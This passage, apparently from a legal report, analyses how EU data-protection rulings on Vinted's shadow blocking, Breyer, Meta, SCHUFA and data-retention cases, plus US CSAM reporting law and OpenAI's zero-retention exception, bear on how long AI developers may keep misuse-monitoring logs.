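| Used personal data for shadow blocking | Lawfulness, because it had no valid legal basis | 5(1)(a) and 6(1) |
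| Could not show how it had handled a request for access to data | Accountability | 5(2) |

Vinted announced an appeal, saying it had found "no legal basis for this decision", according to FashionUnited's *Vinted fined 2.3 million euros for breaching European AVG privacy law*. The company stressed that the case did not involve account security or any misuse of members' data.

On 22 May 2025 the Regional Administrative Court upheld the February 2024 decisions. LRT's *Vinted improperly handled personal data, Lithuanian court rules* (2025) reported that Vinted described the dispute as mainly about how it had communicated with users, some blocking measures it no longer used, and its records of a single reply. Vinted had challenged the fine in a separate case, which was on hold until the ruling on the decisions became final.

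It did not become final, because Vinted appealed. On 12 November 2025 the Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, as both Vinted and the Inspectorate had asked it to do. It was a model case, chosen to settle issues common to 54 similar cases that Vinted had brought against the regulator. The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania's *In a model case concerning the processing of personal data by "Vinted"* (2026) summarises the main questions, two of which bear directly on safety records:

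- how much a company must tell someone who asks for deletion under Article 17;
- whether shadow banning can be lawful if the company does not inform the person individually.

The word "individually" leaves room for a compromise, under which a general warning in the privacy policy might be enough.

The Lithuanian court also asked whether a national time limit for fines can stop a regulator from deciding a cross-border complaint or ordering corrections. Lithuanian law normally allows a fine only within two years of the infringement or, if it is continuing, of its discovery. Vinted could therefore win part of its case because of the time limit, without the Court of Justice approving hidden bans.

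MLex's *Lithuanian data protection questions in Vinted case published by ECJ* (2026) reported on 16 February 2026 that the Court had published the questions. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no judgment and no opinion from an Advocate General, the adviser who often proposes an answer before the Court rules. The Lithuanian court has paused its case, so the finding that Vinted's shadow blocking was unlawful is still open to challenge.

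### Keeping the data and explaining why

The regulator faulted Vinted for not telling users that it had checked for itself whether any ground for erasure applied, and for not telling them which purposes still required their data and for how long. None of the infringements behind the fine was a breach of Article 17. Euronews (2024) reported that Vinted had failed to give users the right to erase their data, which makes the fine sound like a broader ruling that Vinted should have deleted everything.

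In other cases regulators objected to keeping the data. McIntyre's *One-stop-shop Case Digest Legitimate interest* (2026) includes a Bavarian decision on Worldcoin, a foundation that used iris scans to give each person a single online identity. Worldcoin wanted to keep the iris codes of people who closed their accounts, partly to stop people banned by an online service from deleting their codes and registering again. The Bavarian regulator accepted that services may need permanent bans, but objected that "every user is placed under general suspicion". It pointed out that Worldcoin could ask the connected services whether they had banned a particular person. If they had not, Worldcoin had no reason to keep that person's code. The Berlin regulator had rejected N26's list of all former customers for much the same reason.

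Regulators have sided with companies that kept less data. The digest covers a music streaming service and a stock photography site that wanted to stop people from taking repeated free trials. The streaming service kept credit card details and the photography site kept email addresses, both in cryptographically altered form. The Swedish and Romanian regulators accepted that the companies had a strong legitimate interest and needed the data. If preventing repeated free trials justifies keeping an altered card number, an AI developer should be able to keep something similar to stop a banned user from opening a new account, and it would not need the user's chats to do this.

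McIntyre also lists an Irish decision that recognised a legitimate interest in preventing banned users from evading a ban. A user banned on good grounds therefore cannot expect the company to delete all their data on request, but they can expect to learn what it is keeping, why, and until when.

A later decision on Vinted shows how little the company sometimes told users. In July 2019, Vinted blocked a woman's account because it suspected that someone else had accessed it, and asked her for documents to prove her identity. She refused and asked the company to delete the account. Vinted replied that it could not delete a blocked account.

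The State Data Protection Inspectorate found this explanation inadequate in its *Decision on the Complaint* (2025). Vinted might have had a sound reason, since deleting an account at an intruder's request would harm the real owner. But it had not explained why her email address and the code sent to her phone were not enough to prove her identity, or told her that she could complain to a regulator or go to court. Nearly six years after her request, the regulator ordered Vinted to give her a clear explanation within a month, but did not order it to delete the account.

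### Would telling users help the abusers?

Keeping a ban secret can delay a seller's return. A seller of fake handbags who learns that Vinted has blocked him can open another account within minutes. If Vinted explains that it recognised his phone from an earlier banned account, he will buy another phone. But if he thinks his bags are just not selling, he may waste a month before trying again, or give up.

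However, a professional cheat can discover the block by searching for his own listings from a friend's account. An honest seller whom Vinted suspected by mistake is the least likely to check, and she may spend the month listing items that nobody else can see. Since Vinted told users about the block after 30 days, the block could only delay their attempts to open new accounts. Vinted has also stopped using these measures, which suggests that the marketplace can work without them, although it does not prove that fraud stayed at the same level.

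The Lithuanian regulator accepted that Vinted had a legitimate interest in protecting the platform and its users, but found the hidden blocks neither necessary nor proportionate, because less intrusive measures could achieve the same aim. The court's main objection, which McIntyre quotes from its May 2025 judgment, was that someone who does not know about a restriction cannot use their rights to access their data, have it deleted or object. The court added that people need to know what they are accused of so they can stop doing it or defend themselves.

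Vinted could have answered most of this objection without revealing how it detects fraud. It could have told the handbag seller that it had hidden his listings because it believed he was selling counterfeit goods, and explained how to appeal. Knowing he had been caught, he could start again sooner, but the same is true of open bans, which marketplaces use all the time.

Other companies have explained their safety measures to the people affected. In IMY (2021), the Swedish regulator's decision on Spotify, the company said that when a user objected, it told them it did not store card details but used an algorithm to check whether a card had already been used for an offer. This short explanation probably did not make the check easier to evade.

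In an Estonian case in the digest, a ride-hailing company let drivers rate passengers, partly for the drivers' safety, and at first had no adequate legal basis for this. The regulator accepted legitimate interest as the basis after the company explained the ratings in its app, gave passengers a right to challenge them and arranged for a person to review automated suspensions. A badly behaved passenger could use the same information, but the regulator still considered the system suitable for its purpose.

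Regulators have been more lenient about secrecy when companies are detecting fraud. McIntyre found that they gave companies considerable freedom to fight fraud, and two of the decisions concerned checks that users had not been properly told about. A German regulator allowed an auction site to scan visitors' computers for signs that someone else was controlling them, even though the site's privacy statement did not adequately explain this and ordinary users would not expect it. In Sweden, a shop that sold goods on invoice sent customers' order details to a fraud prevention company, but its website mentioned only "external resources". The regulator treated the vague notice as a minor deficiency because customers who buy on credit can expect such a check.

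These decisions are easier to reconcile with the Vinted ruling if we treat detection and punishment separately than if we assume every undisclosed security measure is unlawful. The scan of a computer works whether or not its owner knows about it, and does not itself restrict anyone. Vinted's hidden block imposed a penalty and worked only as long as the user misunderstood what was happening. Similarly, an AI developer has a reasonable case for checking prompts under a general notice, without announcing each check. It has a much weaker case for secretly giving a suspected user worse answers, especially because an innocent person might rely on those answers for a tax return or a medical question.

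### When a platform must give reasons

Legislators have since settled much of this question for online marketplaces. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting provider that restricts a user's content or account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give that user specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and the ways to challenge the decision. The provider does not have to publish its detection method. There is a narrow exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam from automated accounts, so legislators did recognise that notice can sometimes help abusers.

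The duty has applied to all hosting providers since 17 February 2024, which was after the events in the Vinted case. McIntyre concludes that shadow blocking is now prohibited and that the interest behind it would no longer count as legitimate. The second conclusion seems too broad, because keeping abusers off a platform is still a lawful aim. Only doing so secretly is unlawful, although a platform that does this loses whether or not its aim is legitimate.

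A general line in a privacy policy does not replace these reasons. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain, in the context of advertising, that the two laws can require information at different times. The GDPR requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data, while a notice under the Digital Services Act may come after the company has used the data. A marketplace therefore has to warn users in advance that it checks for abuse, and then tell a particular user when it restricts their account.

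No article of the GDPR expressly requires a company to notify someone each time it restricts their account. The Lithuanian authorities based their objection on the general principles of fairness, transparency and lawfulness. The Court of Justice's answer will therefore matter most for services that the Digital Services Act does not require to give reasons, which may include chatbots.

### Deleting the evidence too soon

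A user given only a general reason for a ban knows what the company suspects but may not be able to disprove it. In April 2022 Vinted blocked a man for allegedly using several accounts, some of which it linked to sales of counterfeit goods. He replied that Vinted had linked him to someone else's account, and asked for access to his data and a correction. Nobody could check his claim without seeing the evidence for that link.

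The State Data Protection Inspectorate's *Decision Regarding the Complaint of 25 June 2022* (2025) describes how Vinted's customer service treated his message as a request for deletion and refused it. He corrected the mistake the same day but received no answer until February 2023, after the regulator had intervened. By then Vinted had automatically deleted most of his data, three months after blocking him. The regulator could no longer determine whether the accusation was true.

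The regulator held Vinted responsible for the missing data, because otherwise companies could always avoid a finding against them by deleting the relevant data. Vinted also had clear warning of a dispute, since the man had said he would go to the data protection authority and an employee had wished him "good luck". Vinted's privacy policy allowed it to keep data for up to five years to defend its rights. The regulator issued a reprimand, but could not give the man the evidence he needed.

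The same thing happened to another user, whom Vinted blocked in March 2024. According to the State Data Protection Inspectorate's *Decision Regarding the 05-04-2024 Complaint* (2025), he asked twice for the evidence that he had used several accounts. Vinted acted on neither request and deleted his account in October. The regulator reprimanded Vinted again.

Vinted has a better argument about the missing access request in the model case. The Inspectorate first wrote to Vinted about deletion in October 2021 and asked about access only in April 2023. By then Vinted had deleted the correspondence on schedule. The Supreme Administrative Court has asked the Court of Justice whether a company must keep all of a complainant's data until the complaint is over, including data that the complaint does not directly concern. If the answer is yes, companies would have to keep a great deal of personal data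 just because someone had complained about their privacy practices.

A narrower duty would be enough to protect someone who disputes a ban. An AI developer that bans a user over particular chats should keep those chats, the classification scores and the reviewer's notes until the dispute ends, even if it normally deletes logs sooner. It can delete the user's other chats on the usual schedule. If the developer no longer needs the disputed chats but the user needs them for a legal claim, Article 18(1)(c) of the GDPR lets the user ask the developer to keep them.

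## What the EU's top court accepts as a security reason

National authorities decided the N26 and Vinted cases, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what the GDPR means. The Court has not yet ruled on AI logs, but it has ruled on the visitor logs of government websites, Facebook's collection of data about its users, a credit agency's records of people who had been insolvent, and laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications.

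In these cases a national court normally asks the CJEU how to interpret EU law and then decides the dispute itself. The CJEU can therefore accept that a security reason counts without deciding whether it was sufficient on the facts of the case. A company that cites such a ruling still has to prove that it needs the data.

### A website's own defences

Patrick Breyer, a German privacy campaigner, sued Germany because most of its federal websites logged every visit. Each entry recorded the page, any search terms, the time, the amount of data transferred and the IP address, which identifies the visitor's internet connection. The government said it needed the logs to stop denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with requests until it fails, and to make it possible to prosecute the attackers.

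Under German law at the time, a website could use visitors' data without consent only to provide the service and charge for it. Most legal scholars took this to mean that the site had to delete the data when the visit ended, unless it needed them for billing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed such a strict rule.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU held that German federal institutions may have a legitimate interest in keeping their websites working beyond the individual visit (paragraph 60). It also held that a member state may not rule out a whole category of processing without allowing the interests to be weighed in the particular case (paragraph 62). The Court was interpreting the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but the provision it applied had almost the same wording as Article 6(1)(f) GDPR.

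After the ruling, a misuse-monitoring log can't be opposed simply on the ground that the developer has no further business with a conversation once the model has answered. The ruling gives much weaker support for keeping the conversation itself. The logs in the case contained search terms, but the German court asked only about IP addresses, and the CJEU did not say how long a site could keep even those. A site also needs little more than an IP address and a time to recognise a flood of requests.

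### Facebook's list of reasons

In 2019 Germany's competition authority objected to the way Facebook combined its users' accounts with data from other services in the same group and from outside websites and apps. It found that users had not validly consented. When the case reached court, the German judges asked the CJEU which other legal bases might cover the practice, and listed possible reasons for it. The CJEU answered in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), and the answers that matter most for safety logs are these:

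| Reason | The Court's answer | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | A legitimate interest, if the data are really necessary for it | 119–121 |
| Improving the product | Possibly a legitimate interest, but doubtful that it outweighs users' rights on this scale | 122–123 |
| Sharing information with the police | In principle not a legitimate interest | 124 |
| Promoting safety as a public task | Unlikely that anyone gave a commercial company such a task | 133 |
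| Protecting people's lives | Not available as an abstract, preventive justification | 137 |

On network security, the Court told the German judges to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to protect Facebook. An AI developer that examines prompts sent to its own model is in a better position than Meta was. It would lose that advantage if it bought data about its users elsewhere or merged chat logs with records from its other products.

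The scale of the processing also counted against Meta. In paragraph 118 the CJEU noted that it monitored a large part of its users' online activity, which could make them feel that their private lives were being watched continuously. A person who uses one chatbot for work, medical questions and family quarrels could reasonably feel the same about a log of everything they type.

Article 6(1)(d) GDPR allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life, but the Court refused to let a commercial network use it to justify processing everyone's data just in case. It read the provision as covering specific situations such as epidemics and disasters. A developer therefore could not rely on it to keep its whole log because a user may one day ask for help with a biological weapon, though it might rely on it for the chats of a user it finds planning a murder.

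### Keeping data for the police

A private company may not keep its users' data to help the police unless a law requires it to. In paragraph 124 of *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that a company cannot claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with law enforcement to prevent, detect and prosecute crime, because this aim is "unrelated to its economic and commercial activity". The company can process data for that purpose only where doing so is objectively necessary to comply with a legal obligation. In paragraph 132 the Court applied this rule to storage and told the German judges to check whether any law obliged Meta to store data preventively so that it could answer later requests from the authorities.

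*European Court of Justice in Facebook Ruling Clarifies Interplay Between EU Competition* (2023), by the law firm Clifford Chance, described the judgment as a challenge for ordinary disclosures too, where companies rely on legitimate interest to give data to the police. But the words "in principle" in paragraph 124 leave some room for exceptions, as does Recital 50 of the GDPR for reports in individual cases.

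This ruling can be reconciled with *Breyer*, where the German government kept its logs partly to prosecute attackers, if the test is whose interest the operator is protecting. A website that reports its attackers is defending its own service. If Facebook gathers data to help solve crimes in general, it is doing the state's work without the state's authority or the limits that bind the police.

An AI developer could reply that it wants to find and ban people who break its rules, a business purpose it can pursue without contacting the police. This argument is stronger than the broader claim that crime committed with its model concerns its business because customers and investors avoid a product known for helping criminals. If a court accepted the broader claim, almost any company could store data for the police by citing its reputation, and paragraph 124 would have little effect.

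This distinction affects how long a developer may keep a log. If its reviewers finish their work within 30 days, the developer may not keep the log for a year just because police investigations are slow. A valid legal order for data the developer still holds is different, because the order itself can create a legal obligation.

### Three years in a private file, six months in the public one

Courts released two insolvent people from their remaining debts, and Germany's public insolvency register showed the decisions for six months. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, copied them into its database and kept them for three years, the period set by an industry code of conduct that the responsible privacy regulator had approved. SCHUFA refused to delete the entries, and the regulator found that it was acting lawfully.

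In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), the CJEU accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in checking whether customers can repay, and that such checks reduce the risk of fraud. But it held, in paragraph 99, that the credit agency SCHUFA could not rely on legitimate interest to keep entries about a discharge from debt after the public register had deleted them. By setting a six-month limit for the public register, the German legislature had decided that the debtor's interests outweighed the public's after that time. A longer private record would also spoil the fresh start that the discharge was meant to provide.

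This judgment does not give a developer a time limit for keeping prompts, because no public register of prompts exists. A user's deletion of a chat from her history is only weakly comparable to the register's deadline, because the legislature weighed both sides when it chose six months, whereas her deletion reflects only her own wishes. The comparison is therefore a weak argument that the developer should not keep a hidden copy for longer.

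The Court's reasoning about time is more useful. In paragraph 95, the CJEU accepted that the longer an agency stores such data, the greater the effect on the person and the stricter the requirements for keeping them. In paragraph 92, it explained that the necessity and balancing tests merge when the dispute is about how long to keep data, because deciding whether a shorter period would be enough requires weighing the longer period's harm to people. A developer therefore cannot justify keeping logs for 30 days simply by showing that this catches slightly more misuse than keeping them for seven.

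It also cannot rely on industry practice. SCHUFA's three-year retention period came from an approved code, but under paragraphs 104 and 105 a code cannot change the conditions in Article 6(1) or the outcome of the balancing of interests. If even a regulator-approved code has no such effect, the fact that several AI companies have chosen 30 days proves very little.

SCHUFA had also argued that it could not answer lenders in time if it began collecting data only when one of them asked. In paragraph 91, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether storing the data in advance was strictly necessary when lenders could consult the public register. Developers can make a similar argument about attacks, because the prompts that would explain an attack may be gone by the time anyone notices it. They have a stronger claim that advance storage is necessary, since the only other person likely to have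 an attacker's prompts is the attacker.

### General and targeted retention

The Court has been much stricter with governments. Its data-retention cases concern laws that require telecoms companies to keep traffic and location data. These data show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. General retention covers everyone, while targeted retention covers people or places that objective evidence connects with a crime.

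In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down an EU directive that required general retention for six months to two years. In *Tele2* (2016), it held that national laws could not require general retention to fight crime either. Governments continued to defend such laws, and French and Belgian courts asked the Court to rule on the question again. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020), the Court confirmed its earlier rulings.

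The Court objected that general retention covers practically the whole population, including people whose conduct has not even a remote link with serious crime (paragraph 143). The data must have an objective connection to the aim of retaining it (paragraph 133), and retention must be "the exception and not the rule" (paragraph 142). The Court accepted that the police would sometimes find the data useful, but did not think this justified recording everyone.

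The 2020 judgment also contains a list, in paragraph 168, of what states may still require:

| Data | Purpose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data of all users | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | A limited period, and review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data of selected people or places | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria and a limited period |
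| IP addresses of everyone who connects | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | A limited period and strict rules on use |
| Names and contact details of all users | Crime of any kind | Clear rules and safeguards against abuse |
| Data that a provider already holds and must now preserve | Serious crime | A specified period and judicial review |

Critics thought the first exception undid much of the rule. *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU*, a commentary published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, called it the greatest victory for law enforcement and argued that the Court had implicitly overruled its earlier case law. The Court required each order to have a foreseeable end and a binding review, but a government can renew the order while the threat lasts, which for terrorism can be years.

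Targeted retention can also become general in practice. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) criticise a Belgian law that retains data from selected areas. They say the selection criteria cover almost the entire country. Both work for digital rights groups, EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark. An AI developer could make the same mistake by keeping only "flagged" chats but setting its classifier's threshold so low that it flags a third of all chats.

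The last row of the table describes expedited retention, also called a quick freeze. Once a serious offence has occurred or is reasonably suspected, an authority can order a provider to preserve data that it would otherwise delete. According to paragraph 165, the order may extend beyond the suspect to the victim or their contacts, if those data could help explain the offence. This is a useful model for misuse logs because it lets an investigator keep an attack's history without keeping everyone's history for as long.

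### How separate storage changed the result in 2024

The second *La Quadrature du Net* case concerned illegal file sharing. Organisations representing copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people who shared films or music, and a French public authority obtained the matching names from internet providers. The authority sent warnings and could refer the worst cases to prosecutors. The 2020 judgment had treated general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference with privacy that could be justified only by aims such as fighting serious crime, and most file sharing is not serious crime.

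The full Court avoided the obstacle by reconsidering how serious the interference was. It held that general retention of IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference if the law ensures a "genuinely watertight separation" between the categories of data. An address kept apart from a person's name, location and browsing history reveals little about their life. If nobody can combine the datasets during storage, the state can justify keeping the addresses for a less important purpose.

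The operative part of *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) sets out how such a system must work. The provider must store names, IP addresses and traffic data separately, for no longer than strictly necessary. The authority may match an address to a name only to identify a suspect, and its staff may not track what else that person did online. A court or independent body must review the case before staff connect a repeat offender's name with the titles of the works shared, and that review cannot be fully automated. An independent body must also regularly check that the system is secure and detects offences reliably.

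La Quadrature du Net lost the case, and its *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the judgment a "major U-turn" that allowed automated access for petty purposes without prior review. That complaint is fair for the first identifications, for which the Court required no prior review, but not for repeat offenders. eucrim's *Spotlight ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* finds only a partial departure from the strict approach.

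Separation would help less with a misuse-monitoring log. An IP address alone is just a number, but a single sentence in a prompt may contain the user's name, employer and diagnosis. A developer that stores prompts without account details makes casual snooping harder and limits the damage from a leak. But it cannot plausibly make the argument that persuaded the Court in 2024, that the data alone reveal nothing precise about anyone's private life.

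### The Belgian case on fraud and network security

A pending case on Belgium's data retention law is closer to misuse monitoring than any earlier retention case. Belgium passed the law in 2022, after courts annulled two previous versions. According to CJEU's *Hearing* (2026), it requires telecoms operators to store traffic and location data to combat fraud and network abuse and to keep their services secure. The Belgian Constitutional Court has asked the CJEU whether a state may impose such a duty for all users.

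On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed that the Court find several of the Belgian rules contrary to EU law (summarised in CJEU, 2026). He did not entirely reject retention for security purposes. MLex's *Belgian data law must have strict conditions to protect privacy* (2026) reported that he considers the 12-month duty a breach of EU law unless strict conditions protect people's privacy. Berthélémy and Lund believe the opinion would help the European Commission's plans for new retention rules.

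The opinion does not bind the Court, which appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. If the judges follow it, states will have more room to order general data retention to combat fraud and network abuse, provided the safeguards are strong enough. That would help a developer argue that security can justify keeping data about people who are not suspects, but it would not require chatbot developers to keep such data.

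National courts still apply the older rule. heise online's *Czech Republic* reports that on 8 January 2026 the Czech Supreme Court confirmed that a national duty to store all users' connection and location data for six months violated EU law. Journalist Jan Cibulka had brought the case against the Ministry of Industry and Trade.

### From state orders to a company's own choice

The retention rulings all concern duties that states impose, and none forbids a company from keeping its own records. Most interpret Article 15(1) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which lets member states limit the confidentiality of electronic communications. The directive's confidentiality rules apply to internet access, services that carry signals and services through which people communicate with one another. They probably don't cover a chatbot, because it composes its own answers. The GDPR applies to it instead.

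A chatbot developer's log also differs in substance from telephone records kept under a national law. A telecoms company carries messages between other people, while the developer is in effect the recipient of the prompt and has to process it to answer. Someone who dislikes the developer's log can switch to another chatbot or run a model on their own computer, but nobody could escape a national law on telephone records. A state can also prosecute people for what it finds, whereas the worst a developer can usually do is close their account.

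Some of the Court's reasons for strictness, however, do not depend on the state's involvement. Traffic data worried the judges because it allows precise conclusions about someone's private life, and a year of prompts allows more. In the 2020 case (paragraphs 207 to 212), the CJEU also applied its limits outside telecoms, to a French law that required hosting services to keep data covered by the GDPR. If the French Parliament cannot make a hosting company keep data on all its users to fight crime, it would be odd if the company could do so for the same purpose through its terms of service. Under *Meta Platforms*, the company could not do this anyway, because it has no general crime-fighting purpose of its own.

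The better view is that the retention rulings do not prohibit a voluntary log, but should influence how a court applies the necessity and balancing tests. A developer protecting its own service may keep some data about people who are not suspects, although a state fighting ordinary crime usually may not. The developer should still be able to explain how each kind of data relates to the threat, and why it would be too late to start preserving data once an account looks suspicious.

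The rulings on automated screening transfer particularly well to AI misuse monitoring. In paragraphs 172 to 174 of the 2020 judgment, the CJEU treated automated checks of everyone's traffic data as a serious interference in themselves, even before a person looks at the results. Because such checks produce errors, paragraph 182 requires a person to re-examine a match before the authorities take any measure against an individual. Under paragraph 191, a general public notice is enough for the screening, but if the authorities investigate a match, they must notify the person individually as soon as doing so would no longer endanger their work. The Court has yet to decide in the Vinted case how far a private company must give its users similar notice.

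### Thirty days of every prompt

Suppose a developer keeps all prompts, with account details, for 30 days "to detect cyberattacks", and a user who has opted out of training asks why it still has her prompts. The developer first has to say which kinds of attack it means, because the EU's top court treats them differently.

*Breyer* and *Meta Platforms* give an AI developer a legitimate interest in keeping logs to protect its own service from attacks, such as floods of requests or attempts to steal other users' data. They do not settle whether it may keep logs of a user who asks the model to write malware against a hospital. There, the developer has to rely on its interest in preventing misuse of its product and on the hospital's interest as a third party. If its real reason for keeping the log is that the police may want the prompts later, the log fails under paragraph 124 of *Meta Platforms*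 unless a law requires it.

The provider then has to show that it needs the text of conversations. To detect a flood of requests, it can keep IP addresses, times and volumes, and delete the prompts. With malware, however, the evidence is in the conversation, and a careful attacker may split the work into harmless-looking requests over several days and accounts. That is a good reason to keep the text for some period, but not necessarily for 30 days.

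The developer's own records can help determine how long to keep prompts. Suppose it confirmed 200 attacks last year, and could have found 184 of them with seven days of prompts, but needed up to 30 days for the other 16. Keeping everyone's conversations for the extra 23 days would then have helped in 16 cases. If these included an intrusion at a hospital, and the earlier prompts had looked too innocent for a classifier to flag, the developer has a serious argument for keeping prompts for 30 days. If they were mostly crude password-guessing scripts, or if freezing the flagged accounts on day seven would have caught them, it should delete unflagged conversations after a week.

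Even with good figures, the developer faces the rule on inseparable sensitive data in paragraph 89 of *Meta Platforms*. Under that rule, the whole log would need an exception under Article 9(2) GDPR, and the CJEU did not add one for cybersecurity. This is probably the developer's greatest legal risk, and a shorter retention period would reduce the harm but not remove the problem.

If that objection does not rule out the log, the developer can scan the prompts without showing staff the account names, have a person check each match before banning anyone, and preserve the relevant chats while it investigates. It deletes everything else on day 30. The user's training opt-out does not affect the log, but if she objects to the log itself, the developer must prove overriding grounds for keeping her prompts, as paragraphs 111 and 112 of the *SCHUFA* judgment confirm. If her account has not been flagged,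 a general risk of cyberattacks is unlikely to be enough.

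## Child-abuse material: the exception that survives zero retention

OpenAI makes an exception to zero data retention for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If its systems flag an image as possible CSAM, it keeps the image for an employee to check. US law largely explains this exception, because it requires companies to report such material when they find it and then preserve what they reported. US law does not make companies store data about everyone in advance, unlike the telecoms laws that the EU's top court rejected.

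### What US law requires

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence involving this material must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs this reporting system and makes the reports available to the police. If someone only seems to be planning an offence, the provider may report it but does not have to.

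A "provider" is a company that offers electronic communication or remote computing services to the public. Congress wrote that definition long before chatbots existed, but a service that processes customers' files over the internet fits it fairly well. OpenAI accepts that the duty applies to it.

Federal law does not require providers to monitor their services for child-abuse material, although many choose to (Congressional Research Service, 2022). One reason to leave the choice to them is constitutional. If Congress ordered companies to search, a court might treat them as government agents, and evidence they found without a warrant could become inadmissible.

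Once a provider submits a report, it must preserve the contents for one year, along with other reasonably accessible files that may help explain them. The period was 90 days until the U.S. Congress passed the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act. A provider may keep the material longer, but only to reduce or prevent the sexual exploitation of children online. It must also store the material in line with the federal government's Cybersecurity Framework.

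The REPORT Act also raised the fines. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. But the provider largely decides what a report contains. Section 2258A leaves it to the provider's "sole discretion" whether to include the user's details, the location and even the image itself, so a company can meet its duty with a report that is of no use to the police.

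### A flagged image in a zero-retention account

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company's staff cannot review customers' content, but a footnote makes an exception for apparent CSAM. According to the footnote, the law requires OpenAI and other frontier developers to report this material, and OpenAI will continue to retain flagged images "for manual review and reporting purposes", even in zero-retention deployments.

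The law requires only part of this. The one-year preservation period starts when OpenAI submits a report, and the duty to report starts when it has actual knowledge. An image that a classifier has flagged but nobody has looked at may not have triggered either one. OpenAI chose to scan the image and to hold it until an employee could check it. Both choices are easy to defend, since without them the company would either report people based only on a classifier's flag or delete evidence of child abuse. But if the image turns out to be innocent, OpenAI can't simply tell the customer that the law required it to keep the image.

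Suppose a children's skin clinic uses the model under a zero-retention contract and uploads photographs of a rash. If the classifier flags one, an OpenAI employee will see a patient's photograph, although the clinic was told that no employee would. The footnote sets no deadline for deleting the photograph once the reviewer has cleared it. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, OpenAI should delete it immediately, unless the clinic disputes an action OpenAI took because of the flag.

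The exception covers images, as does most of the legal duty. US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, which can include a realistic computer-generated one, so a written story about an invented child does not trigger a report on that ground. OpenAI therefore does not need to keep a zero-retention customer's text conversations to comply.

A competitor's zero-retention contract may not mention child-abuse images. Its customers should still assume that the exception applies, because a contract cannot release a provider from section 2258A. They should also ask whether the competitor scans uploads, since a company that doesn't scan them will seldom have anything to report.

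### What the report counts measure

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026, containing 126,226 pieces of content. In the same months of 2025, OpenAI sent 75,027 reports. The 69% rise doesn't show how many more people tried to misuse its models, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image and also counts the supplements it sends in serious cases. More users or better detection could also have raised the number.

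Industry-wide totals are harder to interpret. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of those contained information the police could act on. They concerned possible CSAM in data Amazon had collected to train its models, so there was usually no user to identify. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives.

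Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher, had wondered what the Amazon number meant since it first appeared. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she pointed out that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the CyberTipline form for different reasons.

NCMEC's breakdown of the other reports says more about users:

| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| A user engaged with or altered an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
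| A user uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material with prompts | more than 30,000 |
| A company found material in training data (without Amazon's 1.1 million) | more than 12,000 |
| A user generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chat | more than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 |

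In the two largest groups of known cases, the user uploaded a file. A developer that checks uploads can therefore find much of the reported misuse without storing anyone's conversations, which supports OpenAI's decision to limit its exception to images.

Many of the reports were poor. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names twelve companies more than half of whose reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. They include Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. Amazon and X.AI improved their reports in early 2026, and NCMEC could then refer more of them to the police. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to technology companies about the problem that spring, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that false positives also took up time investigators could have spent on real cases.

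### Europe's exemption lapsed and came back

In the EU, the dispute has mostly been about messaging and webmail. The ePrivacy Directive has protected the confidentiality of messages on these services since December 2020, which left companies with no legal way to keep scanning them for abuse. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 gave them a temporary exemption, which legislators later extended to 3 April 2026.

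The European Commission then asked for two more years. Parliament rejected the proposal on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, was gravely concerned about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi blamed the governments and the Commission, calling them "unwilling to move even an inch on safeguards", and described the exemption as permission for mass scanning of private messages.

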